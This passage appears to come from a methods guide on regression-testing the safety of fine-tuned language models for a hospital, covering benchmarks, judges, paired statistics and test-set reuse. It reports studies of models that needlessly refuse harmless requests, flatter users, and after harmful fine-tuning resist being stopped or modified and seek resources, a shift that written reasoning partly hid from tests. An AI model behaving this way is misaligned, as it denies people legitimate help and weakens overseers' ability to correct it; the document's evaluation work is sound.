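Comparing each candidate only with the last one, by contrast, can miss a gradual rise in unsafe answers. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 0.3 percentage points each week, the rate can go from 2% to 5% in ten weeks without any candidate failing. A fixed limit stops this gradual rise, and a comparison catches a sudden jump that stays within the limit, so it makes sense to use both.

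The next choice is whether to use one overall score or a separate score for each hazard. A single score makes candidates easy to rank, but a gain on one hazard can hide a loss on another. Its formula also sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed pedestrian. Borg and colleagues found that the formula for selecting a model contains such trade-offs and concluded that the whole team must agree on them. Separate scores keep the trade-offs visible, but each score is noisier because it rests on fewer tests.

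General benchmarks cost little, allow comparison with other models and cover subjects that a team may not have considered. For instance, few teams would think to test a booking service with philosophical questions, but such questions made Choudhari and Singh's models leak data. General benchmarks can, however, miss the main risks of a particular use. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that the medical safety benchmark MedSafetyBench contains requests such as help with faking a medical degree. A model can refuse all of these and still recommend the wrong dose. OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to what patients ask, but it penalises unsafe content only if clinicians listed it in advance for that question. The hospital should therefore base its decision mainly on tests written for its own use and add a general benchmark to look for problems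 it did not anticipate.

### Harmless prompts and capability

Because a model can pass a test of harmful requests by refusing everything, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* also gave its 72 models harmless instructions. On average they refused 11.9% of these, and 44 models refused less than 10%. Llama-3.2-3B refused 57%, which makes its high refusal rate on harmful requests in Seth and colleagues' study look less impressive. Across the models, the rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal were not significantly correlated, so a team has to measure both.

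Refusing can itself do harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studied how users and mental health professionals view refusals, warns that they can add to a person's distress or interfere with care. In the hospital's chest pain tests, a refusal that does not mention emergency care should count as unsafe. A model can also be too cautious without refusing. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests models that check cancer treatment recommendations, counts it as an error when a model labels a partly supported recommendation as unsupported.

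Fine-tuning can also leave a model unable to give a sensible answer, and a judge may mistake this for a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. For the four datasets with checkable answers, they also measured accuracy on the task.

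Two of the datasets consisted of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, and some models learned to answer everything in that form. When a user asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE", and the automatic judge, Llama Guard, labelled the answer unsafe. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions mostly gave incoherent single-character answers, and the judge labelled many of these unsafe, so the training appeared to raise one Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7%.

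The researchers think "safe" would be the better label. That is reasonable when the request is harmful, but the answer "C" does not help a patient with chest pain. The hospital should count unusable answers separately. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, because a high value can reveal incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the model's task.

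Conclusions about safety sometimes depended on the benchmark or the judge. An 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. For the smallest Llama model, one judge rated fewer answers as harmful as training went on, while another rated more as compliant.

Measuring capability also helps a team choose which version to test for safety. Accuracy was generally highest after the fifth pass, so a team would probably release that version. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, so studies that stop after one pass, such as Seth and colleagues', may overstate the loss of safety in a finished product.

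Protecting safety during fine-tuning can also prevent most of the improvement that fine-tuning is meant to produce. One method reduced the 8-billion-weight Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but the resulting model scored only 49.7% on mathematics, compared with 45.9% before any fine-tuning and 68.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Turning failures into new tests

Test failures can show which properties are missing from the suite. A network may fail on thousands of images, too many for engineers to examine one by one. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called SAFE that sorts the failures by likely cause, using only the images and no access to the internals of the tested network.

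SAFE first uses a second network, already trained on ordinary photographs, to turn each failing image into a list of numbers describing its visual features. It then shortens each list to 256 numbers and looks for *clusters*, groups of images whose numbers are close together. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

One of the networks that Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) tested in *SAFE* judges which way a driver's head is turned. It failed on 1,580 of 2,825 test images, and SAFE sorted the failures into 20 clusters. In some clusters, the head was turned so far that one eye was hidden. Others showed head positions close to the border between two categories, where the training data had gaps. Engineers then judge how likely each situation is and whether it could lead to a hazard. They can retrain the network or change the system, for instance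 by adding a second camera so that both eyes are always visible.

For retraining, engineers supply a pool of new, unlabelled images. SAFE picks those most similar to the clusters, and the number it picks is

test images × 0.3 × share of test images the network got wrong

For a network that detects drowsiness, with 4,232 test images and a 12% error rate, this comes to about 150 images. Engineers label only these and retrain the network on them and the original training data.

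Accuracy improved for all six networks in the experiments, by between 0.79 and 34.18 percentage points. The head-position network's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 69.6%. Most of that gain came from having more data, since adding randomly chosen images raised its accuracy to 66.3%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same test images they had used to find the failures that guided which images to add.

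The evidence that people can interpret the clusters is encouraging but limited. In an experiment with 19 doctoral students, 89% of answers identified the right common feature when students saw five images, compared with 74% when they saw fifteen, though the difference could be due to chance. Inspecting five images per cluster usually covered only a small part of the failures.

To turn a cluster into a test, the team states the cause as a condition, such as "one eye hidden", and sets a threshold for it. The team also needs fresh images of that condition, because the network has already trained on the ones SAFE selected. SAFE is designed to leave out new images on which the network fails for a reason not already present in the test set, so it can refine tests for known weaknesses but doesn't find new kinds.

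### From test results to a failure rate

A regulator may want to know how often the network will fail in use, which a pass on the suite does not establish. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, connect test evidence to such a claim. They use the *probability of failure per demand*, where a demand is any input to which the network must respond:

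probability of failure = sum over all inputs of (1 if the network is wrong, 0 if right) × (probability of that input in use)

The second factor is the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use. A safety suite usually has a different mix. Suppose the hospital's model fails on 10% of chest pain prompts, which make up a tenth of the suite but a thousandth of real conversations. These failures add one percentage point to the failure rate on the suite, but only 0.01 points to the rate in use. To estimate the rate in use, the team has to sample prompts in the proportions found in real use or reweight the results to match them. It still needs the separate chest pain threshold, because a rare failure can be fatal.

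In the framework, a team begins with some confidence in the network, based on how it was built and checked, and updates that confidence as the network handles demands without failing. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require the team to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Zhao and colleagues instead use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only the few beliefs the team can defend and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else.

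Suppose a team is 90% confident that its detector fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and the requirement is at most once in 1,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief falls on a failure rate just above the requirement, where a failure is hardest to provoke. After n demands without a failure, the team's confidence that the detector meets the requirement is at least

A / (A + B), where A = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ and B = 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ

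This gives 95.7% after 1,000 demands and 99.3% after 3,000. The result depends heavily on the initial 90%, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to derive such a figure from most development work. They present the framework without a full case study.

The calculation also assumes that the network and its environment stay the same, and the researchers note that this may not hold after retraining. A team therefore cannot simply credit a candidate with the reference version's 3,000 successes. The researchers point to work on extending the method to changing failure rates, but until a team can justify using such an extension, it has to restart the count for each new network.

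### What nobody thought to test

A test suite can find only the failures that someone thought to test for. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a carnival or a cycling race unlike anything in its training data. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* notes that the ways to give bad medical advice are practically limitless.

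Under ISO 21448, a car industry standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, developers test the dangerous scenarios they know about and separately search for unknown ones, which they add to the known scenarios. Even a large developer can overlook an obvious test. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, when it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

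## Measuring whether safety changed between two versions

Suppose the hospital's next candidate answers 28 of the 1,000 prompts in the safety suite unsafely, while the reference version answered 20 unsafely. The candidate may be less safe, but the count can also rise when the network has not changed, because language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice and a judge may give the same answer different labels. To interpret the eight extra unsafe answers, the team has to know how much the count varies by chance.

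### How much results vary by chance

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation and usually picks one at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model takes the most probable continuation, so in theory it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

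Computers round off long sums, and the rounding can depend on the hardware or on the other requests the computer is handling. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmarks twice on an unchanged Llama model, and 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Moving the model to different hardware or software changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the answers. Even at the lowest of these rates, 13 results would change in a suite of 1,000 prompts.

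Safety verdicts on the same model and prompt can also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent. The labels varied most where it was unclear whether the model should refuse. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same label.

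A single answer per prompt is therefore a rough measurement. For one of the models, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The hospital should test at the temperature it uses with patients, because they never get answers generated at temperature 0.

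Retraining adds further variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and, separately, on an equal number of Alpaca examples. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five different seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including a follow-up experiment, they tested 150 checkpoints on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score was the share of requests for which an automatic judge found that the model had given substantial help.

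Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination, so the loss of safety was not due to one particular seed. The size of the loss was much less certain. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference came from randomness in the answers, because scores also varied across five tests of the same checkpoint. That variation was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model, when asked to write something mean about Asian students, rebuked the user in one run and produced xenophobic abuse in another.

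Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the loss of safety came from the new content or from fine-tuning itself. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had the Llama model answer them, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting models were far less harmful than those trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than at the start after one pass through the data, but slightly less safe by the end. Most of the loss therefore came from what was new in the content or style of the original answers. The experiment covers only one small model, but a team could use the same method to estimate how much its own training procedure changes safety when the data contains almost nothing new to the model.

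The researchers could not separate these causes in a commercial model. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's service, its harmfulness score fell, probably because OpenAI added safety measures during or after the training.

### What a different seed can explain

Differences between seeds also make it harder to say that one training method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated the effect for networks that analyse medical images. They added the variation between seeds to the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images:

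variance of the difference = variance from the test images + seed variance of method A + seed variance of method B

Testing on more images reduces only the variance from the test images. Suppose each method's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is typical of the studies Sanchez and colleagues collected. The difference in accuracy between two methods then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even with unlimited test images. They conclude that one method has to beat the other by more than 3 points before anyone can safely claim it is better. Their estimates come from datasets with only a few hundred images, and they expect less variation on larger ones.

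*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model. When the same fine-tuning was repeated with new seeds, results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar allows for, because that error bar covers only the choice of test questions.

The seed is not a source of error if the hospital wants to know whether this candidate is less safe than the version in use. An unlucky seed produces a network that really is less safe, and patients would be talking to that network. To find out whether this week's training data made the model less safe, the team has to train with several seeds, because a single bad candidate might be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues' scores of 0.73 and 0.82 can both be accurate for the networks they were measured on, but neither score alone describes the effect of training on Dolly.

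### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

The hospital gave both versions the same prompts, so it can see which verdicts changed. In this example, 14 prompts changed from safe to unsafe, and six changed from unsafe to safe.

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference version safe** | 966 | 14 |
| **Reference version unsafe** | 6 | 14 |

The 980 prompts with the same verdict for both versions reveal nothing about which version is safer. If the versions are equally safe overall, each of the 20 changed prompts is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The team can therefore ask how often 20 tosses of a fair coin give at least 14 heads. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 60,460 do, so

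p = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.058

This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the versions are equally safe. The method is an exact McNemar test, one-sided here because the team is checking only whether safety got worse.

Comparing only the totals, 20 and 28 out of 1,000, treats them as results from two unrelated sets of prompts and gives a p-value of about 0.12. Pairing gives stronger evidence because both versions tend to fail on the same difficult prompts, and that shared difficulty cancels out. For typical language model benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. They designed their version of the test to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had damaged it. With about 20,000 questions, the test detected a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 percentage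 points.

The test compares how many results got worse with how many improved, because the total number of changes is a poor guide on its own. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, one compressed model changed 8.7% of the results without losing accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a drop that was very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test gives every prompt the same weight, so improvements on minor prompts can offset dangerous new failures, and the team still has to read the newly failing cases.

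Averaging several answers to each prompt can make the comparison more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the test's limited sample of questions. Averaging reduces only the noise in the answers, but this was the larger source in most of the comparisons Wang examined, once the results had been paired. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to tell them apart. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

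After averaging, each prompt has a share of unsafe answers instead of a single verdict, so the coin-toss calculation no longer applies directly. Kübler and colleagues describe a replacement that repeatedly swaps the two versions' scores at random and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one.

They also suggest saving money by removing questions whose result rarely changes. In one large benchmark, nearly half the questions gave the same result in all ten trial runs, and the remaining questions still detected most of the changes that compression caused. Removing such questions from a safety suite is riskier, because compression leaves a model roughly as it was, while retraining can break behaviour that has always been reliable. The only prompt that would reveal such a failure may be one that no earlier version has failed.

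### When the test finds no significant change

By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The hospital's p-value of 0.058 is just above that threshold. If the suite had contained twice as many prompts, with the same proportions of results, 28 prompts would have become unsafe, 12 would have become safe, and the p-value would have been about 0.008. The unsafe rate rises from 2% to 2.8% in both cases, but the larger suite gives stronger evidence that safety changed.

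A small suite will often miss a decline of this size. Suppose that 70% of changes between the two versions really are for the worse. If the results of 20 prompts change, at least 15 must be new failures for the test to reach significance, which happens only about 42% of the time. If the results of 40 prompts change, the test detects the decline about 81% of the time.

"No significant change" therefore does not mean "no change". *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains to biologists that a p-value can be evidence against the assumption of no effect, but never for it. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* adds that many nonsignificant effects would very likely have been significant with a larger sample. In safety testing, the mistake also rewards teams for using fewer prompts, because the fewer they use, the more often their candidates will seem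 unchanged.

Halsey recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead. For the hospital's 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the unsafe rate runs from about −0.1 to +1.7 percentage points. The data are compatible with no deterioration, but also with a rate that has nearly doubled. In an equivalence test, the team decides beforehand the largest increase it would tolerate and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit is one percentage point, the hospital has not shown that the candidate is acceptable, and it needs a rule for unclear results.

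A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of n independent answers without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a team that sees no failures in n answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. If the candidate passes all 100 chest pain prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below the hospital's limit of 0.5%, the team would need about 600 prompts without a failure.

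### Testing many categories at once

When a team tests each hazard separately, every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the hospital divides its suite into 20 categories and tests each one at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The team would then investigate a nonexistent problem in about 64% of its cycles. It would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

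The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each category needs a p-value of 0.25% or lower. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes the tests much less sensitive. A category with five newly failing cases and no improvements has a p-value of about 0.03, which would be significant if it were the only test. The stricter threshold requires nine newly failing cases and no improvements, which is almost a fifth of the prompts if each category has 50.

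Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to combine the categories into one decision. Adding up all the changed cases works best if the decline affects most categories. If it affects only one, it is better to take the category with the most striking decline and simulate coin tosses to estimate how often chance would produce one as striking in any of the 20 categories. Fisher's method, a standard formula that combines the p-values of all the categories, does reasonably well in both situations. The researchers suggest raising an alarm if any of the three methods gives a p-value below the limit. This can raise the rate of false alarms up to threefold, although the increase was smaller in their simulations.

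These methods deal with many tests in one cycle. Reusing the same prompts every week causes a different problem, because the team's choices gradually adapt to them.

### Calibrating a safety test

A laboratory checks a balance by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known mass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the same idea to safety tests of two open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B answers directly.

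The tests included 30 questions about self-interest, which checked whether a model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. Another 30 checked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six paraphrases. The tests also included 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. A larger model judged whether each answer was *aligned*, meaning that it showed the desired behaviour.

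Kaplan first ran a *null test*, in which each model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was noise. On self-interest, the share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two sets. In 2 of 40 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a real difference, which is the number expected by chance.

To check that the tests respond to a real change, Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, some with correct answers and some with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers to produce changes of known strength, and compared the results with those of a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. This separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. When all the training answers were harmful, Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest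 fell by 12 points.

The hospital can use this design to find out whether a doubtful batch of conversations is causing harm, but it should base its release decision on a comparison with the version in use. Fine-tuning Llama on correct medical advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, a loss that a comparison between the two fine-tuned models would not show.

Kaplan also measured the sources of noise. When the judge rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than making the judge more consistent. Paraphrases help less than new questions because a model tends to answer all versions of a question the same way. In some comparisons, the variance was three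 times what it would have been with independent answers.

From these figures, Kaplan calculated the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. It was about 3 points on self-interest when Qwen reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, whose answers varied more. For refusals, which were tested with only 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Rare failures require especially large samples, since telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

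Whenever the tests found no significant change, Kaplan also reported how large a change they could have missed. Self-interest in Llama fine-tuned on correct advice did not change significantly, but the tests could not rule out a change of 8.6 points, so reporting only "no change" would have been misleading.

A decline may not show up in an overall score, even in a well-designed test. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, fully harmful training lowered the overall share of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan had picked out self-interest because of its large decline, so the 18-point figure was probably too high. The main experiments therefore used new questions, which produced the 12-point fall.

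### A change that reasoning hid

The most surprising result came from testing Qwen with its written reasoning switched on and off. The table compares each model with the one fine-tuned only on correct advice, and gives the share of harmful answers to 240 medical questions outside the training data.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned answers on self-interest, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Same, reasoning off |
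|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct ones, and the tests were precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model gave aligned answers 30 points less often. A team that tested only with reasoning on would have had good statistical evidence that the model was unchanged, but no evidence about its behavior with reasoning off. This matters because operators often shorten the reasoning or switch it off to save time and money.

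Brief reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the model trained on 75% harmful answers, the decline was 21 points without reasoning but 5 points when the model reasoned for up to 256 *tokens* (words and parts of words) before answering. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model apparently wasn't planning something harmful and then concealing it.

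Kaplan offers several possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. And because the reasoning model's answers were already nearly perfect, small differences were harder to see, although this cannot account for a gap of 30 points. The next experiment would be to fine-tune on examples that include reasoning and see whether the effect disappears.

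Readings of the network's internal activity did reveal the change. On a measure associated with seeking power, the model trained on 75% harmful answers had moved 71% as far as the one trained on 100%. But fine-tuning on correct advice had already moved this measure about twice as far as the harmful content did, without worsening the model's behaviour on self-interest. A change in such a measure shows that training has altered the network, but the team needs to compare it with the change from harmless training to tell whether it is dangerous.

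The study covers two small models, and most of the harmful shares rest on a single training run. Kaplan also used different servers for some of the measurements with reasoning on, which could shift results by up to 3 points, too little to explain the gap between reasoning on and off. If the hospital's model can reason, the team should test it with reasoning on and off, and with the same reasoning limit it will have in the clinic.

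### How far to trust the judge

Every figure so far depends on someone or something labelling the answers. Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge is good enough for detecting change, because if it makes the same mistakes with both versions, the mistakes cancel out in the comparison. The argument fails if fine-tuning changes the style of the answers and the judge reacts to that change.

*Lost in Refusal* tested this in Korean. The judge was a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. After the researchers fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions, the share of answers to harmful prompts that the guard flagged as unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three seeds. Native speakers then read answers from the original model and one of the fine-tuned models without knowing which was which. On the prompts used for this comparison, the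 guard had measured a rise of 14.1 percentage points. Three readers from outside the team also found that the fine-tuned model was less safe, but they found smaller rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points.

One of the researchers had also read two smaller samples. Unsafe answers rose from 1 to 5 among 94 prompts and from 5 to 11 among 145, but neither rise was statistically significant. Because the samples were small and both changed in the same direction as the other readings, the lack of significance is weak evidence against a rise.

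The guard also flagged the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless prompts 5.5 percentage points more often. If that increase was purely a reaction to style, and the guard reacted the same way to answers to harmful prompts, the real rise on harmful prompts would be about 7 points instead of 12.7. This is a rough estimate, because the harmless prompts were written to look dangerous and nobody read those answers. Results for a second model, from IBM, were less clear. The share of answers the guard flagged rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of the four readers found a significant rise. The paper concludes that the rise in that model is likely but not established.

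The paper's findings on small updates and news summaries may also overstate the harm, because they rely on the same guard. The hospital can address this problem fairly easily by running the judge on harmless prompts for both versions and asking a doctor to read a sample of the changed cases without knowing which version wrote which answer.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of statistical test. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, 2026) describes a procedure for reviewing updates that compares two versions on a fixed safety suite and recommends releasing the update, blocking it or referring it for further review. An exact paired test, applied to ten pairs of models with 12 judge set-ups for each pair, rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Replacing it with another paired test changed the outcome in only one of 96 comparisons. But the number of judge set-ups that led to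 a block ranged from 0 to 11 of the 12, depending on the pair of models.

Part of that range must reflect real differences between the updates, since some may have been safe and others not. But where 11 of the 12 judges led to a block, a team using the twelfth would have released the update. A judge can also be consistent without being useful. For example, a judge that calls every answer safe is perfectly consistent, but no update will ever fail its test. Using 300 cases labelled by five people for comparison, Han and colleagues found that some judges gave stable verdicts that carried little information.

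Better instructions alone may not correct the hospital's judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. The hospital considers it unsafe to refuse to answer a patient with chest pain without mentioning emergency care, but many general judges are likely to treat any refusal as safe. The team should therefore include some of these refusals, labelled by doctors, among the answers it uses to check the judge.

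## Keeping the tests valid when they are used every cycle

The hospital's 1,000 prompts measure safety well the first time the team uses them. After thirty weeks, the same prompts and judge can give a misleading result even if nobody has changed them. The team may have adapted its choices to the prompts, the check may have become part of the training, or the judge may no longer work as it did.

### How a team overfits to its own tests

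Suppose the hospital trains 20 candidates that are all equally safe, with a true unsafe rate of 2%. Each should answer about 20 of the 1,000 prompts unsafely, though chance will move some counts higher and others lower. If the results vary independently, the lowest of the 20 counts will typically be about 12. The team picks the candidate with that count and reports an unsafe rate of 1.2%, although the same candidate would give about 20 unsafe answers on 1,000 new prompts. Much the same happens if the team tries one idea a week for 20 weeks and keeps whatever seems to help.

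This is *adaptive overfitting*. The developers' choices have come to depend on the prompts, even though nobody has trained on them. A *held-out test set* is test data that has influenced neither the training nor the developers' choices, so it stops being held out once the developers act on its results. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* that rerunning the same tests before every release, as software developers usually do, carries a serious risk of overfitting when the software is a trained model.

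A larger test set can stay valid through more reuse. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for continuous integration, the practice of testing software automatically after every change. Users state a condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one", together with a tolerance and a reliability, and the tool calculates how many labelled examples the test set needs.

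The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality. Take n examples drawn independently, each of which the network gets right or wrong, and a network that does not depend on those examples. The probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most

e^(−2nε²)

If the team accepts a probability δ of such an error, it can set this expression equal to δ and solve for n:

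n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), ln(1/δ) is about 9.21 and 2ε² is 0.0002, so testing one model takes about 46,000 labels. The same formula works for the rate of unsafe answers, where the dangerous error is underestimating it.

If the team tests 32 models, or about one a day for a month, it has 32 chances of an error. It can divide its error allowance equally among the tests, giving each δ/32, as it does when testing many categories at once. The formula then gives 63,381 labels. The increase is modest because n grows only logarithmically with the number of models.

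That calculation assumes that the developers never learn the results. If they do, each new model may depend on the test data through the earlier results, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. Renggli and colleagues get around this by counting every model that the developers could submit. If the developers learn only whether each model passed, and follow a fixed strategy for reacting to passes and failures, their second model can be one of two, depending on the first result. The third can be one of four, and after H tests there are 2^H possible sequences of results. The strategy determines the whole tree of possible models before anyone draws the test data. A test set large enough to test every model in the tree reliably is therefore large enough for whichever models the developers submit.

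Each possible model therefore gets an error allowance of δ/2^H, and the formula becomes

n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

For H = 32 the tree has more than four billion branches, but the number of labels needed is still manageable because it grows with the logarithm of the number of branches. The table gives the number of labels at a reliability of 0.9999.

| Tolerance | One model | 32 models, results hidden from developers | 32 models, pass or fail shown to developers |
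|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,843 | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| 2.5 points | 7,369 | 10,141 | 25,113 |
| 1 point | 46,052 | 63,381 | 156,956 |

At a tolerance of one point, a new test set for each of the 32 models would take about two million labels in total, far more than reusing a test set would if the team plans for reuse.

The guarantee requires more labels when developers learn more from each test. If they see scores to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, a test has 1,001 possible results instead of two. By the same argument, 32 tests at a five-point tolerance need about 46,000 labels instead of 6,279. Developers learn much more still if they read the individual answers.

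The guarantee is almost useless to the hospital. With 1,000 prompts, 52 weekly results shown to the developers and a reliability of only 95%, the formula gives a tolerance of about 14 percentage points, while the rate the hospital wants to measure is about 2%. This tolerance covers the worst case, in which the developers happen to make the series of choices that makes the results most misleading. The real error is probably much smaller, but the team cannot find out how small by running the old prompts again.

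### Who sees the results

Renggli and colleagues separate an integration team, which supplies the test set and decides what a model must achieve, from a development team, which submits the models. In the strictest mode, ease.ml/ci accepts every submission and emails the real result to an address the developers cannot read. This keeps the number of labels needed low, but it is hard to combine with a gate that blocks bad candidates, because developers will notice when their candidate is not deployed.

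The tool also counts how often the team has used a test set. When the count reaches the planned number, the tool alerts the integration team that a new set is needed. The developers can then use the old one for everyday experiments, so the labels are not wasted.

In a third mode, the developers learn of every failure, but the team retires the test set as soon as a candidate passes. The history of a set in use can therefore only be an unbroken run of failures, which leaves H possible histories instead of 2^H. The team needs no more labels than if it hid the results. This mode suits a team waiting for a rare, large improvement. The hospital expects most of its candidates to pass, so it would use up a test set almost every week. It could instead retire the set after the first failure, which the tool also allows.

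Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models that one team had entered in a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in messages. The developers would have wanted to keep the eighth model, based on the scores on their own development data. The system kept the seventh when it used the 5,509 test items that the organisers released after the competition, under all three acceptance conditions the researchers tried. The seventh model was also the most accurate on those items, so in this small example the team's own data favoured a model that did not do best on new data.

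Someone has to read the newly failing cases to find out how dangerous they are, so a safety team cannot hide every test case from its developers. The hospital can keep its 1,000 prompts as a working suite that everyone may read, and ask doctors outside the team to write a second, held-out set. The developers learn only whether a candidate passed the second set. If both sets cover the same hazards in the same proportions, a growing gap between their unsafe rates suggests that the team has adapted to the working suite. New prompts also help when real inputs move away from the test data, a change that Renggli and colleagues acknowledge their tool cannot detect. For example, patients may start asking about a medicine that did not exist when the doctors wrote the prompts.

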